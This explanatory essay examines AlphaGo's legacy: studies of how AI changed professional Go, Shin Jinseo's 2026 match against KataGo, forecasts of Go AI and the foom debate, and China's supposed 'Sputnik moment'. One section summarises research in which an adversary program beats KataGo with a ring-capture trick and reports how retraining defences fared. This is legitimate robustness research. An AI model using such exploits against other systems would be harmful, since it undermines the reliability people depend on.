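The broader hope that such machines can help people in general grow is easier to test in Go than almost anywhere else, because records of professional games go back centuries. The best-known study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

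To measure the quality of human moves, they had KataGo choose its own best move in every position and compared that move's chance of winning with the human move's. If KataGo's move has a 55% chance and the human's has 52%, the human move scores 100 − (55 − 52) = 97. To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before, and rated the game as more novel the earlier that move came.

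The quality of professional play had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee, and then rose sharply. Novelty also jumped, with players leaving known sequences of moves sooner, although it should have kept falling as the stock of old games grew. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points on the 100-point scale, and novel moves by about 1.1. Novel moves had been about 0.6 points worse than other moves on average before AI, and the gap shrank to about 0.1 afterwards.

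Perhaps they had simply memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game is new and nobody can have memorised the position. Those improved as well.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, and found the same improvement.
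- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database, dated just before the arrival of superhuman programs, so that copies of those moves would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

Together these tests make it unlikely that memorisation explains everything. The last test is the weakest, because 600,000 moves make up only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, far fewer than professionals could explore with a program at home.

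A before-and-after comparison alone cannot show that AI caused the change, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the better play. Other research offers evidence that AI was the cause. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study of Korean players in the army, who had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. It also describes work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the improvement began when a free program appeared in early 2017 and that younger players gained more. This timing matters for the film's argument because it suggests that professionals improved by studying with a program every day rather than by watching move 37.

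KataGo is also an imperfect measure of skill, because players who learn to favor the moves it favors will score better by its standards. It is so much stronger than any human that most of the improvement is probably real. But the study doesn't cover the later stages of the game, and its measures could not detect what Lee says he lost, because a professional can play better moves and still find the work less meaningful.

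### Originality and sameness

Several researchers have asked whether AI made professionals more original or more alike. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) cites an analysis of 300 years of games in which human moves increasingly match those of a program similar to AlphaGo's successor, with a steep rise since 2017. This is compatible with the rise in novelty, because if everyone drops the old openings and adopts a program's ideas, their games will differ from past games but resemble one another.

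Over a longer period the change looks smaller. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI disrupted opening moves only modestly and briefly. Variety has declined recently, but Beheim links this to players competing in a few large groups instead of many small ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, puts the peak of variety in the early 1980s, long before any program could have been responsible. However, Beheim measures variety by the first two moves, which is a coarse test because many of AlphaGo's surprises, such as leaving a corner sequence early, come later in the game.

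In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked at whole positions instead. They measured "tension", or how far the fate of each group of stones and each disputed area depends on the others. When tension is high, a player cannot settle one part of the board without affecting the rest. Professional games became more tense between 1980 and 2026, with a peak in 2016–2019, and are now close in tension to the programs' own games. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that AI helped people to stop simplifying positions too soon.

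That may be right for the years after AlphaGo, but the rise began around 2008. Go programs were then far too weak to teach professionals much, so something else must have started it. Human players also still make more mistakes as the fighting builds up, while the programs' error rates stay low.

Lee's recent remarks suggest that copying AI was a stage. At a conference in September 2026, reported in 장's *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (2026), he said that after years of studying AI, players understood it well enough to start playing a human kind of Go again. He estimated that a professional who understands even three out of ten AI moves can be among the top players. In a lecture that July, covered in 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해”* (2026), he had said that AI widened the gap between the top players and the rest because the top players use it better. This is one expert's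 impression, and the studies of average quality can neither confirm nor refute it.

### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

Lee illustrated the gap with Shin Jinseo, a fellow South Korean and the world's top-ranked player. Lee called the difference between them "heaven and earth" and said he would now need a head start to play Shin. In July 2026, Shin took a two-stone head start himself in a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul.

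| Game | Date | Winner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo | Shin Jinseo resigned after 245 moves |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin Jinseo | Won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin Jinseo | Won by 11.5 points |

Shin Jinseo's opening defeat by KataGo looked like a repeat of 2016. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reported that the best human player had again failed to beat AI. Shin had hoped to win all three games, but now thought that winning even one would be hard. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in game two he chose a long, established corner sequence, which filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He still thought at one point that he was losing. In game three he again avoided fights where he could.

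After the match, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called the result a surprising and encouraging sign of human capabilities. The win was a considerable achievement because KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten other professionals who had the same head start, as the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo pointed out in a comment quoted in 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

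But it does not reverse the result of 2016, because Lee had no head start. With two stones, Shin Jinseo began game three 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning, and finished 11.5 ahead. His lead shrank by even more in game two. Players who are ahead often give up points for safety, so these figures don't measure the difference in strength exactly. Without the two stones, though, both scores would have been defeats.

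The time limits also favoured Shin Jinseo. He had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while Lee had two hours and then three periods of 60 seconds. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not calculate while Shin Jinseo was thinking. But KataGo is stronger than the program Lee faced, so the match does not show how Shin Jinseo would have done against the AlphaGo of 2016.

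## The match as a sign of AI progress and as China's Sputnik moment

The film includes the claim that AlphaGo arrived years earlier than expected. Others later claimed that it spurred China into action, but that claim is not in the film.

### Was AlphaGo a decade early?

After Fan's defeat, a newsreader in the film says that researchers have solved Go "a decade earlier than expected". DeepMind had made much the same claim in its *Nature* paper, and Hassabis repeated it in 2026, writing that AlphaGo reached the milestone "a decade before many experts thought possible". But nobody had surveyed the experts, and the forecasts on record differ.

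| Forecaster | Year | Forecast for Go programs |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer | 2011 | Better than any human in about four years |
| Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone | 2014 | Perhaps ten more years |
| Michael Bowling, who built a near-perfect poker program | 2015 | Five years at most |

The ten-year forecast came from Coulom, who knew computer Go as well as anyone, and was not DeepMind's invention. Yamashita made a much closer forecast by extending the trend in the programs' strength.

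The head starts that programs needed against professionals show a similar trend. In 2008, MoGo, which Silver had co-created, became the first program to beat a professional with a head start, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* (2026). MoGo needed nine stones, and Zen needed four in 2012. At that rate, the head start would have disappeared in 2015, the year AlphaGo beat Fan. But progress slowed after 2012, as Zen's defeat by a German amateur in 2015 showed. AlphaGo was therefore close to the older trend but far ahead of its rivals.

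Some of that lead came from resources. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2016 that the jump looks smaller after accounting for them, and *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) also points out that AlphaGo used far more hardware and data than earlier programs. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. The project had a team of 15 to 20 people, while one or two people at Facebook built darkforest, which also used neural networks and climbed two or three amateur ranks in a few months.

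More hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2200 to well over 3000. A player rated 800 points above an opponent is expected to win about 99 games in 100, and that gap is roughly the difference between a good amateur and a professional. Hardware doesn't fully explain AlphaGo's strength, however, because it beat other programs almost every time even on a single machine.

Surprising the experts is also different from breaking a trend. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. The group had confirmed only about five jumps of more than ten years in any technology. If "a decade early" meant a decade ahead of the trend, AlphaGo would be among them, but the record in Go does not show a jump that large.

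### How fast AI passes human level

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the important thing was how briefly programs and top players had been evenly matched. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), he argued that human ability covers a small part of the range of possible ability, so an improving program soon passes through it. He joked that AI had been level with the best Go players for a week in late January. Early in the first game, he had said that a 3–2 result would surprise him most, because DeepMind had set the date in advance and AlphaGo was unlikely to be exactly as strong as Lee by then.

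Grace (2020) says in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's much shorter figure, because Grace starts with beginners and Yudkowsky is talking about the best players. Programs spent decades at amateur level and then passed the professionals in a year or two. Which figure matters depends on whether people would notice, and prepare for, a machine still at amateur level.

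Yudkowsky also saw AlphaGo as support for his side of a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", the idea that a single AI project might improve so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. Hanson expected advanced AI to need many specialised parts from many companies. DeepMind had instead overtaken everyone in Go with one big idea, without buying parts from other makers of Go programs.

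Hanson replied in *How Different AGI Software* that this is normal for a narrow product, since a small, secretive team can sometimes make a large advance in one piece of software. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at almost every mental task that matters to an economy, is closer in scope to a nation than to a firm. Nations advance steadily because their progress is the sum of thousands of small innovations. Hanson did not rule out foom, but he asked its proponents to compile data on software projects and show that AI innovations were unusually large and general.

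### AlphaGo Zero

The argument resumed in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. This program learned without human games, used one neural network instead of two, and after three days of self-play won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky stressed that it had discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and played better as a result. Hanson had expected such knowledge to slow AI down. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI.

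Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple tools that beat humans at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, and that adding AlphaGo Zero to them was little evidence about whether a few such tools could run an economy. This is a good reply about Go, where a program can play itself millions of times and always learn who won, which few other tasks allow.

It has held up less well as a prediction. General-purpose language models now do a huge range of work with a fairly simple design, which favours Yudkowsky. But they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so human knowledge still mattered. Several companies also have models of similar strength, and none is as far ahead of the others as DeepMind was in Go.

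In a statement carried by the Future of Life Institute (2017), Hassabis said AlphaGo Zero showed how much progress was possible "even with less computing power and zero use of human data". The new program did need far less hardware to play a game, but OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero.

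### Beating a superhuman program

Yudkowsky had laughed at the professionals who thought they saw AlphaGo making mistakes. After AlphaGo lost game four through real mistakes, he added a note to his article. It said there might be a wider range than he had thought in which a machine is better than people overall but has flaws that a person can find and exploit.

Later research on KataGo supports the note. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

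The adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by luring the program into forming a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until the stones can't be saved. The method also works against other leading programs, and a human expert can learn it and win without a computer's help. The expert needs no head start, unlike Shin Jinseo in July 2026.

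KataGo's developer began adding examples of the trick to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

- **Training on hand-made examples.** KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, but a retrained one used a larger ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at a very high search setting.
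- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The resulting program could beat every earlier adversary. A new one, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defender, won 81% of games at a moderate search setting. At high settings the defence held up better.
- **A different kind of neural network.** Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, the design behind language models. Ring attacks beat that too.

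Researchers suspect that self-play leaves weaknesses in Go programs, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn to handle a strategy those copies don't try. AlphaGo also relied on self-play, but outsiders can't test it for such weaknesses because DeepMind never released the program.

These results make it harder to claim that a program has passed human level. Grace dates that point in Go to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. A version from that October won 89 of 100 games against the one Ke Jie had faced, so by this reasoning it would be the favourite against him even if the older version could beat him just over 11% of the time. This assumes that a player who beats a second player will also tend to beat anyone the second player beats. That is usually true, but amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals.

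### The film on AI risk

Between games two and three, the film spends a few minutes on whether AI is dangerous. A DeepMind team member says commentators have been calling AlphaGo "he" and "she", although it is a very simple program. Another speaker complains that every article about risk comes with a picture of the Terminator and says, in Coconote's transcript, "We're really closer to a smart washing machine than Terminator". The film also includes the concern that researchers might cross into danger without noticing, followed by the reassurance that people are already thinking about it and that a working group of companies such as IBM and Microsoft could agree on best practices.

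The washing machine was a fair comparison for AlphaGo, which could only play Go, but it no longer describes AI well. Hassabis now writes that AGI is "on the horizon" and describes DeepMind systems that prove theorems and propose scientific hypotheses. The proposed working group did come about in September 2016, before the film was finished, when DeepMind, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon announced the Partnership on AI. But it is a voluntary body, and the film doesn't address what would happen if a company ignored its advice, or if competition put cautious companies at a disadvantage. All the reassurance comes from people close to the technology, including one who says "we're leading the discussion on this".

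### What DeepMind traces back to AlphaGo

In his anniversary essay, Hassabis credits AlphaGo with heralding the modern era of AI. He was more cautious when he told Fast Company Middle East that "maybe, looking back on it now, it was the beginning". His company now sells Gemini, a family of general-purpose models, so he stands to benefit from a history that leads from AlphaGo to Gemini.

Some of the links are closer than others. He calls AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, AlphaGo's most direct descendant, and it combines a language model with the same kind of search and reinforcement learning. AlphaEvolve also works by search and is fairly close. AlphaFold's link is weaker because it learned from protein structures that scientists had already worked out, not from self-play. Its connection to AlphaGo is mostly through DeepMind's people and confidence. Gemini uses some of AlphaGo's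 techniques for reasoning, but its basic design is the transformer, which researchers at Google Brain, then separate from DeepMind, introduced in 2017.

### The Sputnik claim

The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 alarmed Americans, and within a year Congress had created NASA and put new money into science education. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee argued that AlphaGo had a similar effect on China. More broadly, he argued that the main discoveries in AI had already been made and that success now depended on applying them, which favoured China because it had plentiful data, hungry entrepreneurs and an active government.

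Kai-Fu Lee qualified his own comparison, writing that the excitement in China did not quite rival the American reaction to Sputnik, though it spurred on the country's technology community. People who repeat the phrase "Sputnik moment" usually drop that qualification. Lee had run Google's business in China and then founded Sinovation Ventures, which invests in Chinese AI companies, so he stood to gain if investors believed that China was now taking AI seriously. But his work also gave him a close view of what Chinese founders were doing.

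The film could not have made his argument because it premiered in April 2017, a month before one of the two matches the argument depends on and three months before the government plan that supposedly resulted from them.

### Two matches and a plan

The label "Sputnik moment" sometimes refers to Lee's defeat in March 2016 and sometimes to Ke Jie's in May 2017. Ke Jie played a newer version of AlphaGo in Wuzhen, in eastern China, and lost 3–0, the first game by half a point. His defeat seemed more likely to shock the country, since he was Chinese, 19 years old and ranked first in the world. But the authorities stopped Chinese media from showing the games live, whereas Americans in 1957 could pick up Sputnik's signal on a radio. The authorities gave no reason for the ban, and people have suggested both wounded pride and hostility to Google, whose search engine China blocks.

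| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | China's "Internet Plus" policy lists AI among its priority areas |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee in Seoul |
| 16 March 2016 | China's legislature approves a five-year plan that includes AI |
| 17 March 2016 | South Korea announces its AI investment |
| May 2016 | Chinese ministries issue a three-year AI plan |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes two reports on AI |
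| March 2017 | The Chinese premier's annual report mentions AI for the first time |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie in Wuzhen |
| 20 July 2017 | The State Council, China's cabinet, publishes its national AI plan |

The July 2017 plan called for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan a year. Kai-Fu Lee pointed out that it appeared less than two months after Ke Jie's last game against AlphaGo. The match came too late to have caused the plan, because the State Council dated the document 8 July, six weeks after the match, and a plan that covers research, industry, education, law and defence takes much longer to prepare.

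Lee's defeat came 16 months before the plan, early enough that it could have influenced it. The best evidence that it did is a New York Times report from the day the plan appeared. Two professors who had advised the government said that the match had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians and helped bring new money into the field. They were in a position to know, but the newspaper did not name them, and they were describing other people's motives.

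Earlier policies show that the government was already moving in this direction. Lawmakers had received the draft five-year plan on 5 March 2016, four days before Lee's first game. *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treats the 2017 plan as a turning point but also traces earlier policies. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places China's approach to AI within a long tradition of using science to develop the country and build the state.

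The 2017 plan does not mention Go or AlphaGo. It says that the major developed countries have made AI a national strategy, which suggests that the White House reports influenced it more than the match did. The omission does not rule out the match as an influence, because a government would be unlikely to cite a humiliating defeat in an official document. The match probably helped officials who already wanted an AI policy get attention and money for it. There is no good evidence that China would have gone without a national plan if Lee had won.

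### South Korea's response

The term "Sputnik moment" fits South Korea better than China. On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee's last game, the South Korean government pledged about 1 trillion won (some $860 million) for AI over five years, along with a research centre backed by companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. Officials must have had some of the plan ready, since two days is too short to design a five-year programme. But Park named the match as a reason for acting, which no Chinese leader did.

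South Korea's pledge was much smaller than China's trillion yuan, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the pledge was a promise to spend money and the trillion yuan was a target for the size of an industry.

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, American commentators called it a Sputnik moment, this time for the United States. ChinaFile's *Is China About to Produce the Next 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025) asked which Chinese technology might cause another. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) rejected the label and blamed it on Western analysts with a "Cold War mentality".
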